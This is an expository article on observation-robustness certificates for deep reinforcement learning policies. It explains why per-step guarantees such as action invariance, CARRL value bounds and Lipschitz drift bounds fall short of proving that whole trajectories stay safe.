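# Per-step observation certificates and the safety of whole trajectories in reinforcement learning

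## What a per-step certificate promises

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system, the agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for good results. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A small change to a neural network's input, even one a person would not notice, can change the output completely, and a robot with imperfect sensors receives slightly wrong inputs all the time.

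In the late 2010s, researchers began to apply proof techniques from image classification to this problem. These techniques produce per-step certificates. Each certificate is a proof about the policy's output at one state, and it holds for every observation within a fixed distance of that state. But an episode may run to hundreds of steps, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and errors that are harmless individually may build up. How far per-step certificates support conclusions about whole episodes depends on exactly what each one proves.

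### The decision process

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2021) simulated a robot that has to cross a floor to a goal while an obstacle moves across its path. The robot travels at one metre per second and at every step chooses one of 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The robot's reading of the obstacle's position is noisy, so the obstacle may be some distance from where the reading puts it.

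The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, the true state contains the positions and velocities of the robot and the obstacle. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of true states, observations and actions is a trajectory. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

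Many agents learn an action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value. When a neural network estimates these values, the agent is called a deep Q-network, or DQN.

None of the five parts marks a state as unsafe. In the robot's task, a collision counts only as a loss of 0.25, which a high enough chance of reaching the goal can outweigh.

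### Errors in the observation

In a standard Markov decision process, the agent observes the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a sixth component, a set $B(s)$ of the observations that the agent may receive when the true state is $s$. At each step, an adversary, written as a function $\nu$, picks one observation from $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$. The adversary can represent a deliberate attacker or the worst case of ordinary measurement error, such as a GPS error that sends a car into a wall.

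A toy environment in the same paper shows how much damage observation errors alone can do. It has three states and two actions, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the best policy earns a return of 100 from every state. An adversary that may show any state in place of any other can make this policy choose wrongly at every step, which reduces the return to 0. A policy that ignores its input and picks each action with equal probability earns 50 with or without the adversary. This is an extreme case because $B(s)$ contains every state, whereas practical work keeps $B(s)$ small.

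Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout the episode. They leave adversaries that have memory or change strategy to future work. For a fixed policy, they prove that finding the worst such adversary means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the action is the choice of false observation. A policy's worst-case return is therefore well defined, but computing it requires the transition probabilities $p$, which the designer of a learned controller often does not know.

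The usual choice for $B(s)$ is a norm ball, which contains all observations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one. With the most common measure of distance, the $\ell_\infty$ norm,

$$B(s)=\{\hat s : \lVert \hat s - s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

so that no coordinate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. In the Atari video games on which Zhang and colleagues tested their agents, the observation is a screen image and $\varepsilon$ was 1/255 of the brightness range, a single grey level. A robot's inputs have no such common scale, because a position, an angle and a speed come in different units. Everett and colleagues therefore gave each coordinate its own limit, and set all of them to zero except the two for the obstacle's position. Some noise has no hard limit at all. For a sensor with Gaussian errors they suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to twice the standard deviation, for 95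 percent confidence, which leaves the rarer large errors outside the proof. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) raises a further objection to a single fixed limit: policies are more sensitive in some states and coordinates than in others, so a limit that suits one environment or learning algorithm may not suit another.

Zhang and colleagues centre the ball on the true state, which is known in a simulator. A robot in operation has only its observation, so Everett and colleagues centre the ball there instead. If the observation lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true state, this ball contains the true state, because distance is symmetric.

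### Bounding the output of a network

The common certificates all rest on calculating the limits within which each output of the network must lie, given that the input is somewhere in the ball. Testing inputs one by one cannot establish these limits, because a continuous ball contains infinitely many inputs. Bound propagation instead computes bounds that hold for the whole ball, layer by layer through the network.

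A typical layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function to each sum, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The sum lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and after the ReLU the result lies between 0 and 0.3. These limits then bound the inputs to the next layer, and the same calculation is repeated up to the output.

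This is interval bound propagation, the version that needs the least computation. It adds only about twice the computation of running the network, according to Zhang and colleagues, but its limits are very loose. Linear relaxation gives tighter limits. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which keeps track of how each unit depends on the original input. The enclosure loses precision only at units whose sum could be either positive or negative, like the one above, because elsewhere the ReLU is already a straight line. Everett and colleagues used a method of this type, and in the collision task a decision took 1.85 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.30 for the network alone.

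Exact limits can also be computed in principle, but for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and solving it often takes too long for networks of a reasonable size. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes the choice of method as a trade-off between computation time and conservatism. Speed is still a concern, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest that compares verification tools by scalability and speed.

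### Three kinds of certificate

For an agent with a short list of actions, the usual certificate is action invariance, which means that the agent chooses the same action for every observation in the norm ball. Let $a^*$ be the action that the network prefers at $s$. For every other action $a$, the verifier computes an upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)$ that holds for all $\hat s$ in $B(s)$. If none of these bounds exceeds zero, no observation in the ball can give another action a higher Q-value than $a^*$, and the verifier certifies the step. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a simpler sufficient condition, which is that the range of possible Q-values for $a^*$ does not overlap the range for any other action. For the robot, action invariance could mean that it still chooses "turn six degrees left" wherever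 in the ball the position reading falls. The reward and the transition at that step then stay the same.

A robot with a continuous steering angle needs a weaker property, because almost any change in the input will move the angle a little. Here Zhang and colleagues use the limits on the network's outputs to compute a number $U_s$ such that

$$\lVert \pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\rVert \le U_s \quad\text{for all } \hat s \in B(s).$$

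The certificate thus limits the possible actions to a bounded set, for example all steering angles within two degrees of the one the robot would choose with a perfect reading. Where the policy adds random variation to its actions, the bound applies to the average action that the network outputs. The bound is in degrees of steering, and to convert it into a bound on reward or distance from the obstacle, an engineer has to know how the environment responds to a slightly different action. Zhang and colleagues consider this hard for all but the simplest environments.

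Everett and colleagues certify a value instead of an action. Their algorithm, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), is an addition to a DQN that has finished training. Given an observation $\hat s$, it computes for each action a lower bound $Q_l(\hat s,a)$ on the network's Q-value over all states in the ball, and takes the action whose lower bound is highest. Suppose that the value of driving straight on ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on where in the ball the obstacle really is, and the value of swerving from 0.5 to 0.6. A plain DQN whose reading puts the obstacle far away drives on. CARRL swerves. With upper bounds $Q_u$ from the same machinery it also limits how much the agent gives up by not knowing the true state $s$:

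$$\max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_{\text{CARRL}})\;\le\;\max_a Q_u(\hat s,a)-Q_l(\hat s,a_{\text{CARRL}}).$$

In the example the loss is at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

This bound applies to the network's estimate. It carries over to the actual return only if the network has learned the optimal values, which Everett and colleagues assume, though they acknowledge that real training falls slightly short of this. If every estimate were within $\alpha$ of the truth, the limit on the loss would have to grow by $2\alpha$, but nobody has a general way to prove such an $\alpha$. The certificate also accounts for only one wrong observation, not several in a row, because the optimal value is defined for an agent that acts on correct observations from the next step on.

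In the simulations, CARRL reduced collisions when the position readings were wrong. But with a very large ball, of radius 2.0, the robot moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to loose bounds. They suggest that another cause is that cautious actions can take the robot into states far from those in its training, where the learned values are unreliable.

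A reader can't tell from the word "certified" alone which property has been proved. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for instance, certification means a provable lower bound for a trained policy under bounded observation errors, and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, gives statistical guarantees.

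### Soundness and incompleteness

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies holds. It is complete if it can also correctly decide whether any given property holds. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so a property it fails to certify may still hold.

A step without a certificate may still be perfectly robust, because the verifier's bounds can be wider than the network's true range of outputs. Suppose two hidden units both copy the same input $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. Interval propagation bounds each unit between 0 and 1 but does not account for the shared input, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. A verifier using these bounds cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5, even though it does. Linear relaxation would solve this case, but its bounds are also loose at the ReLUs it has to enclose, and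 they get looser as the ball grows. For one large ball in the collision task, the lowest Q-value that Everett and colleagues found by exhaustive sampling was 0.3, while the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16.

A certificate from a theoretically sound verifier may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the output a network would give with full-precision arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. They built networks that detect such details of the computer they run on and change their behaviour, which misled every verifier the researchers tested. The networks were designed to do this, so they are weak evidence that an ordinary trained policy would violate its certificate, but they show that the proof alone cannot rule this out.

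A certificate also covers only the state at which it was computed. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because training with such bounds does not certify data that the verifier has not yet been run on.

### The two claims side by side

A trajectory-level guarantee is a proved statement about a whole episode, for example that the robot does not hit the obstacle within $T$ steps. It applies to the closed loop of policy and environment, in which each action affects the next observation. The table compares this guarantee with action invariance.

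| | Per-step claim | Trajectory-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\pi(\hat s)=\pi(s)$ for all $\hat s\in B(s)$ | $s_t\notin S_{\text{unsafe}}$ for $t=0,\dots,T$, for all $s_0\in S_0$ and all $(\hat s_0,\dots,\hat s_{T-1})\in\mathcal V$, where $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\pi(\hat s_t))$ |
| States | One state $s$ | All starting states in $S_0$ and whatever follows from them |
| Dynamics | Absent | $f$, which gives the next true state |
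| Horizon | Absent | $T$, the number of steps |
| Unsafe set | Absent | $S_{\text{unsafe}}$, for example all collisions |
| Adversary's behaviour over time | Absent | $\mathcal V$, the permitted sequences of observations, with each $\hat s_t$ in $B(s_t)$ |

For continuous actions, the bound $U_s$ replaces the equality in the per-step formula, and for CARRL a bound on Q-values replaces it. Neither change introduces $f$, $T$, $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ or $\mathcal V$. Although a Q-value estimates future return, it serves in the proof only as a network output.

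The trajectory-level formula simplifies one that Everett gives for linear systems with bounded sensor noise. Everett's version also allows disturbances to the motion, requires the system to finish in a goal set, and relies on reachable sets, which contain every state the closed loop can be in at a given step. The function $f$ here is deterministic. If transitions are random, the claim must either hold for every possible outcome or come with a probability.

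A designer can also state the trajectory-level claim in terms of reward. Oikarinen and colleagues define a policy's worst-case reward as the lowest expected total reward over all permitted sequences of perturbations, and call it practically impossible to evaluate. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, and the number of trajectories to check grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Even if wrong readings could lead the robot to only two different actions at each of 100 steps, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of actions.

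## Why an unchanged action is not a safe action

Suppose a verifier certifies action invariance at every step of an episode. A short induction then shows that an attacked run must be identical to the run without an attack, even though none of the certificates involves the dynamics. The attacked run is therefore safe only if the original run was safe.

### When every step has a certificate

Take a recorded episode in which the robot from the collision task observed its true states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ correctly. Write each transition as

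$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the random draw at step $t$, for example a chance change in the obstacle's course. The verifier has proved action invariance at each $s_t$ for radius $\varepsilon$. Now run the episode again from $s_0$ with the same draws, and let an adversary replace each observation with any $\hat s_t$ in the norm ball around the current true state.

The two runs start in the same state. Suppose they still agree at step $t$. The false observation lies in $B(s_t)$, so the policy chooses $\pi(s_t)$, as it did in the recording. The same state, action and draw lead to the same $s_{t+1}$, so the runs also agree at step $t+1$. By induction, they agree to the end and earn the same rewards. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for an agent that played the video game Pong, where the verifier certified every action.

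The adversary can be as clever as it likes. It may remember earlier steps or change strategy halfway, since every observation in the ball leads to the same action. The other conditions are stricter:

- The start and the random draws must match the recording. With a different draw the obstacle might turn left instead of right, and the robot would pass through states that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to enumerate all the random starts of a game, so even a perfect record in Pong covers only the episodes they tested.
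- The error must stay within $\varepsilon$ at every step, and the adversary must affect nothing but the observations. A push that moves the robot itself breaks the argument even if every action stays the same.
- The policy must have no memory. A robot that averages its last five readings still carries the earlier false ones when it chooses its next action.
- If the policy makes random draws of its own, these must match too.

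### One missing certificate

If the verifier certifies every step except $k$, the two runs still agree up to and including $s_k$. The attacked robot may then take a different action and reach a state that is not in the recording. The certificates for later steps remain true, but they apply to states the robot may never visit. In a 100-step episode with 99 certified steps, a gap at step 3 leaves only the first two actions guaranteed, while a gap at step 98 leaves the first 97.

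To continue the proof past an uncertified step, an engineer has to simulate every action the policy might take there and then certify the states that follow. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified steps, there are $m^n$ trajectories to run (Zhang and colleagues print this as $n^m$). Kumar, Levine and Feizi make this their main objection to step-by-step certification in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argue that once a single step fails certification, the guarantee on total reward is either empty or impractical to compute. They instead certify the total reward directly, using a statistical method that allows individual actions to change.

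### Certified mistakes

If the recorded run ends in a collision, the induction proves that every attacked run ends in the same collision. Action invariance therefore does not make a policy safe. A policy that always drives straight ahead satisfies it at every state and for every $\varepsilon$, but collides with any obstacle in its path.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class, with a constant expectation of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, yet the classifier's accuracy is low. A certificate, they point out, measures the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Researchers often describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example (an input altered to cause an error), which assumes that the present prediction is correct. Researchers can check this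 assumption with labelled test data, but the user of a deployed model usually cannot. The present input may itself be an adversarial example and still have a certificate.

The problem is worse for a policy, because a recorded action is only what training produced, and there is no correct label to compare it with. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates may give users a false sense of security, but they argue this point without a study of users. A constant policy is an extreme case, since training normally rewards an agent for doing the task well, but a policy can still gain invariance by ignoring useful information, as in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example.

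Invariance can even cause a mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign them a different class. The changes were small enough that certified models provably gave the same answer as before, which was now wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on these images. The robot has the same problem if an obstacle moves ten centimetres into its path and its policy is certified to keep the same action under a shift of that size.

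What a designer wants is a property of the action's consequences. Call an action safe at a true state $s$ if, after taking it, the agent can still avoid every unsafe state for the rest of the episode, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of such actions. Action safety is then the condition

$$\pi(\hat s)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\quad\text{for all }\hat s\in B(s).$$

If the agent takes a safe action at every state it reaches, it never enters an unsafe state, because each safe action leads to a state where a safe action still exists. Action invariance implies action safety only if $\pi(s)$ is a safe action at $s$, which the verifier does not check.

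### States that need different actions

A policy also sometimes cannot have both properties. Suppose the verifier has certified two states $s$ and $s'$ that are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their midpoint $m=(s+s')/2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of each, so it belongs to both norm balls. The two certificates therefore give $\pi(m)=\pi(s)$ and $\pi(m)=\pi(s')$, so $\pi(s)=\pi(s')$.

Now suppose the robot is so close to an obstacle that it can pass only on the side with more room. If the obstacle is 6 centimetres left of centre, the robot has to turn right, and if it is 6 centimetres right of centre, the robot has to turn left. The two states are 12 centimetres apart. With an $\varepsilon$ of 10 centimetres, any policy certified at both must take the same action at both, so it will cause a collision in one of them.

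In either state, the sensor may report that the obstacle is dead ahead, and a policy without memory must respond to that report the same way in both. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and $A_{\text{safe}}(s')$ have no action in common, every such policy fails action safety in at least one of the two states. A policy that chooses at random still has some chance of failing in at least one of them. A better verifier would not prevent this, so the designer needs a more accurate sensor or a policy that keeps the robot away from such positions.

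The agent could also decline to choose an action when a reading looks doubtful. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra output that marks inputs the method cannot certify. With this output, states that require conflicting actions must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, instead of $2\varepsilon$, so the gain is at most a factor of two. To see why, suppose that two such states, $s$ and $s'$, are within $\varepsilon$ of each other and that the agent must still act on every correct reading. When it receives the reading $s'$, it has to take the action that $s'$ requires, because the reading may be correct. But the true state may be $s$, where that action is unsafe. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves more generally that a robust detector for attacks at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a robust classifier for attacks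 at distance $\varepsilon/2$, although the construction takes too much computation to be practical. A moving robot also has to do something while it declines to choose, and braking is not safe everywhere.

### Why certification must fail somewhere

The argument for two states extends to a chain. Suppose the obstacle can be anywhere from one metre left of the robot's path to one metre right of it, and $\varepsilon$ is still 10 centimetres. Eleven positions, 20 centimetres apart, span this range. If the verifier certifies the policy at all 11, the robot must take the same action at each neighbouring pair, and therefore at both ends of the range.

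Suppose a policy with a discrete set of actions is certified at every state in a path-connected region, meaning that a continuous path inside the region joins any two of its states. Finitely many states can always be placed along such a path with gaps of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the policy must choose the same action throughout the region. A policy that uses two actions there has a decision boundary between them, and no sound verifier can certify the states less than $\varepsilon$ from that boundary. The uncertified zone is often wider than this because bound propagation is incomplete.

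In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove the corresponding result for classifiers with real-valued inputs. If a classifier gives more than one answer, there is a point at which it is not robust for any $\varepsilon$, however small. They illustrate this with a simple linear classifier trained on five numbers, which changes its answer at about 0.6946. One of the training points, 0.7, is robust up to a radius of about 0.0054, but the point where the answer changes is not robust at any radius, and testing only the five training points would not reveal this.

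Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that trying to certify robustness is necessarily futile. That follows only if certification requires a certificate at every possible input. The certificate at 0.7 is still true, and a per-step certificate guarantees robustness only at its own input.

How much the boundaries matter depends partly on how much of the state space lies near them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that such states are rare. They prove that every state whose $\varepsilon$-ball contains a change in the optimal action lies within $\varepsilon$ of a tie between optimal actions or of certain jumps in the optimal Q-values. In a $d$-dimensional space, they estimate the total volume of these states to be roughly of order $\varepsilon^d$. That estimate fits ties at isolated points. But where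 a region of left turns meets a region of right turns, the ties usually form a surface, and the affected states fill a layer on both sides of it, whose volume shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. In ten dimensions, halving $\varepsilon$ divides $\varepsilon^d$ by 1,024 but only halves the layer's volume.

An agent can still visit a region often when its volume is small. A controller that balances a pole on a cart switches between pushing left and pushing right when the pole is near upright, and a good controller keeps the pole there. The theorem also describes the optimal policy, while a learned network may have many more boundaries between actions. Li and colleagues construct an example in which the average gap between the learned and optimal Q-values is arbitrarily small, yet almost every state has an observation within $\varepsilon$ that leads to a worse action.

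### Pixels and steering angles

The conflict is much milder in video games with a tiny $\varepsilon$. When the ball in Pong moves by one pixel, some pixels change from dark to bright, which is far more than $2\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is a single grey level. Two screens that require different moves are therefore rarely close enough for their norm balls to overlap, and the chain of states breaks. A policy can be certified at every screen the game produces and still use all its actions, as long as its decision boundaries run through images that never occur. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose method trained agents on four Atari games that earned nearly the same reward with and without an attack on the screen image.

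Izza and Marques-Silva describe an even simpler exception. If inputs can take only certain values and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap between them, the ball contains no other possible input, so the certificate holds trivially. Zhang and colleagues allow a change of one grey level, which equals the gap, so their certificates are not trivial in this way. The robot's case is closer to that of a camera filming an obstacle that slides smoothly from left to right. Apart from rounding, the images form a connected chain, so certification must fail somewhere along it, though if $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the stretch where it fails may be very short.

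With continuous actions, the bound $U_s$ takes the place of strict invariance. For two states within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, comparing both actions with the action at the midpoint gives

$$\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert\le U_s+U_{s'}.$$

The policy can thus vary gradually. If $U_s$ is three degrees at each of the 11 obstacle positions, the steering angle may differ by up to six degrees between neighbouring positions and by up to 60 degrees from one end to the other, for example from 30 degrees right to 30 degrees left.

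But a steering angle that varies continuously from right to left has to pass through zero, so for some position of the obstacle the robot drives straight ahead. If the obstacle is close and in the robot's path at that position, they collide. A sudden switch between the two turns would avoid this, but small values of $U_s$ rule out sudden switches. Gradual steering therefore makes certificates possible at every state, but it does not resolve the conflict between states that need opposite turns.

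### Safety depends on the true state

An action can also change without any loss of safety, so a missing certificate is not evidence of danger. On an open floor, the robot may drive straight or turn six degrees left depending on the error in its reading, but it reaches its goal either way. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Pong, where moves made while the ball is far from the paddle matter much less than those made as it arrives.

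Telling harmless changes from dangerous ones requires looking at what happens in the environment. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) argue in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* that safety can only be defined on the true state. In their driving simulations, the agent sees an image of the road. Whether two cars have collided depends on where they are, and an attacker can change the image without moving either car. They therefore specify a set of unsafe true states, and an attack succeeds if it brings the car into that set at any step within the horizon. They aim for a proof that allows the attacker to change the car's action, as long as none of the possible actions leads to an unsafe state.

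They also separate safety from reward, arguing that attacks are rare and that when one happens, the designer cares about avoiding a crash, not about efficiency. In their highway task, the agent earns 0.5 for high speed and loses 1 for an unsafe state, defined as a collision or a distance of less than one unit from another vehicle. Two rewards for speed therefore offset one near miss, so a lower bound on the total reward cannot rule out near misses. According to *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), earlier experimental studies found that observation attacks could cause safety violations without reducing task reward.

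This definition requires knowing the true state. Wu and colleagues assume that it is available during training, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but requires careful logging on a real road. They do not assume that the car knows it while driving.

### What the agent can prove at run time

The induction placed every ball around the true state, but a robot in operation can check action invariance only in the ball around its observation $\hat s$. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$, a successful check proves that $\pi(\hat s)=\pi(s)$, so the robot takes the action it would have taken with a perfect reading. If the check succeeds at every step, the induction applies again, and the robot has followed the trajectory it would have followed without errors. It can confirm this only step by step, because it cannot check readings it has not yet received.

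The run-time check and a certificate at the true state can disagree. Suppose the policy switches actions when the obstacle is 15 centimetres right of centre, and $\varepsilon$ is 10 centimetres. If the obstacle is at 6 and the reading is −2, the ball around the reading runs from −12 to 8 and the check succeeds, even though a reading of 16 was also possible and would have changed the action. If the obstacle is at 0, no permitted reading can change the action, but a reading of 8 gives a ball from −2 to 18, and the check fails.

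Doubling the radius removes both discrepancies. A ball of radius $2\varepsilon$ around the observation contains $B(s)$, so a successful check over that ball proves that the policy chooses the same action throughout $B(s)$. Conversely, if the action stays the same within $2\varepsilon$ of the true state, the ordinary check can succeed for every permitted reading. Without that margin, an attacker can push readings towards a boundary and trigger false alarms, which matters if the robot brakes whenever a check fails.

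All of this depends on the assumed $\varepsilon$. If the reading is wrong by 50 centimetres, the check may still succeed, but the ball no longer contains the true state, so the proof does not apply to it. The check cannot detect this, which is why Cullen and colleagues' point that adversarial examples can have certificates too matters in practice.

For safety, a different calculation is needed. Once the robot has chosen an action $a=\pi(\hat s)$, what the policy would have done with another reading no longer matters. The uncertainty is about where the obstacle is, and the robot needs to know that

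$$a\in A_{\text{safe}}(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in B(\hat s).$$

If a robot's sensor puts an obstacle one metre away and the reading may be off by up to $\varepsilon = 10$ centimetres, a proof that driving on is safe must cover every distance between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. Such a proof requires knowing how the robot and the obstacle will move. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and Everett and colleagues' CARRL come close to this, but both rely on learned Q-values rather than the set of safe actions, $A_{\text{safe}}$, which a safety proof needs.

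## How small action errors grow over a trajectory

The induction for unchanged actions fails when actions are continuous. If the bound $U_s$ lets a false reading move the steering angle by up to two degrees, the attacked robot may be in a slightly different place after one step. It then starts the next step with an error in its position and adds a new error in its action. The certificates limit only the action error added at each step. How the position error changes over later steps depends on the dynamics and on how the policy reacts.

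### The drift recursion

We again compare the recorded run and the attacked run from the induction, with the same start and random draws. The attacked run now has its own true states $s'_t$, and its false observations $\hat s_t$ come from $B(s'_t)$. The state drift $e_t=\lVert s'_t-s_t\rVert$ is the distance between the two runs at step $t$.

A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Ld$. Suppose the dynamics have constant $L_s$ for changes in the state and $L_a$ for changes in the action, and the policy has constant $L_\pi$. Suppose also that the certificates limit the change in the action to $U$ at every state of the attacked run. The actions in the two runs then differ by at most $U$ because of the false observation, plus at most $L_\pi e_t$ because the robot is in a different place. This gives

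$$e_{t+1}\le L_s e_t+L_a(L_\pi e_t+U)=\rho\, e_t+b,\qquad \rho=L_s+L_aL_\pi,\quad b=L_aU.$$

Both runs start at the same state, so $e_0=0$, and applying the inequality $T$ times gives

$$e_T\le b\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{T-1})=b\,\frac{\rho^T-1}{\rho-1},$$

or simply $bT$ if $\rho=1$.

Suppose each step adds a new error of $b=0.01$ metres and the episode lasts 100 steps. With $\rho=1.05$, the drift can reach about 26 metres. With $\rho=1$ it can reach 1 metre, and with $\rho=0.95$ it stays below 0.2 metres however long the episode lasts.

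When $\rho$ is above 1, early errors have the largest effect. At $\rho=1.05$, a one-centimetre error at the first step can grow to 1.25 metres by step 100, even if every later reading is correct. These figures are worst cases, reached only when errors keep pushing in one direction. The drift summed over all steps grows even faster. *SegDiff* (2026), which uses a similar recursion for robot arms, finds that this sum grows with at least the square of the episode's length when $\rho=1$.

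The recursion needs certificates at the states the attacked robot visits, not only at the recorded ones. It also fails for a policy that chooses from a few discrete actions. Such a policy has no Lipschitz constant because its action jumps when drift carries the robot across a decision boundary.

### Tighter certificates and larger drift

The formula $\rho=L_s+L_aL_\pi$ treats every reaction of the policy as if it made the drift worse, although a good policy steers back towards its path. Suppose a robot's sideways offset $x$ grows by 5 percent per step if it does not steer, and the robot corrects by one tenth of the offset $\hat x$ it observes:

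$$x_{t+1}=1.05\,x_t-0.1\,\hat x_t.$$

The separate constants add up to 1.15. With $b=0.01$ metres, using 1.15 as $\rho$ in the recursion gives a bound of about 78 kilometres on the drift after 100 steps. But with a correct reading the next offset is $0.95\,x_t$, so an engineer who knows the dynamics can set $\rho$ to 0.95, the Lipschitz constant of the whole step $f(s,\pi(s))$. If the reading is wrong by at most $\varepsilon=10$ centimetres, the correction is wrong by at most one centimetre, and the drift stays below 20 centimetres.

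Changing the strength of the correction changes both $U$ and $\rho$:

| Correction per step | Certified change in action, $U$ | $\rho$ | Largest drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the observed offset | 0.1 cm | 1.04 | 124 cm |
| 10% | 1 cm | 0.95 | 20 cm |
| 50% | 5 cm | 0.55 | 11 cm |

The robot with the tightest certificate drifts furthest because it barely reacts to its sensor, whether the readings are false or show real drift. If it ignored the sensor altogether, $U$ would be 0, but the displacement from any sideways push would grow by 5 percent per step. Training a policy only to make $U_s$ small may therefore weaken the feedback that keeps the robot on course.

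### A bound on lost return

Zhang and colleagues offer a bound that requires no Lipschitz constants. Their Theorem 5 compares $V_\pi(s)$, the policy's expected return from state $s$ with correct observations, with $\tilde V_\pi(s)$, its expected return under the worst adversary:

$$\max_s\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

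$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If a false reading raises the probability of swerving from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of driving straight by 0.01, the distance is 0.01.

The constant comes from Achiam and colleagues' work on constrained policy optimization, which bounds the difference in return between any two policies. Zhang and colleagues apply this bound with the attacked policy as the second policy. The 1 in the brackets accounts for rewards the agent loses immediately by acting differently, and the fraction accounts for rewards it loses later because different actions lead to different states.

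With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 9,900, so $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. Returns range from −100 to 100 times the largest reward, a span of 200 times that reward. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01.

Theorem 5's limit is large mostly because of the worst environments, not because of a careless proof. For example, suppose a robot on a narrow bridge earns 1 for every step it stays on and −1 for every step after it has fallen off. With correct readings it never falls, and its return is 100. If false readings make it step off with probability 0.01 at each step, its expected return is about −0.5. The loss is 100.5, and the theorem allows up to 198. For very small probabilities, the loss here exceeds the theorem's limit by about 1 percent, because the proof mistakenly averages the immediate losses over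 the steps instead of adding them up. Adding them gives a constant of $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000 at this discount factor, so the practical conclusion is the same.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) studies a related problem, planning with slightly wrong transition probabilities. It shows that the usual bounds overestimate how these errors compound and become vacuous at large discount factors, and it derives a tight bound to replace them. A similar refinement could keep the bound for observation errors below 200 at every distance, but at a distance of 0.01 the bound would still have to be at least as large as the loss on the bridge, which is half of the range.

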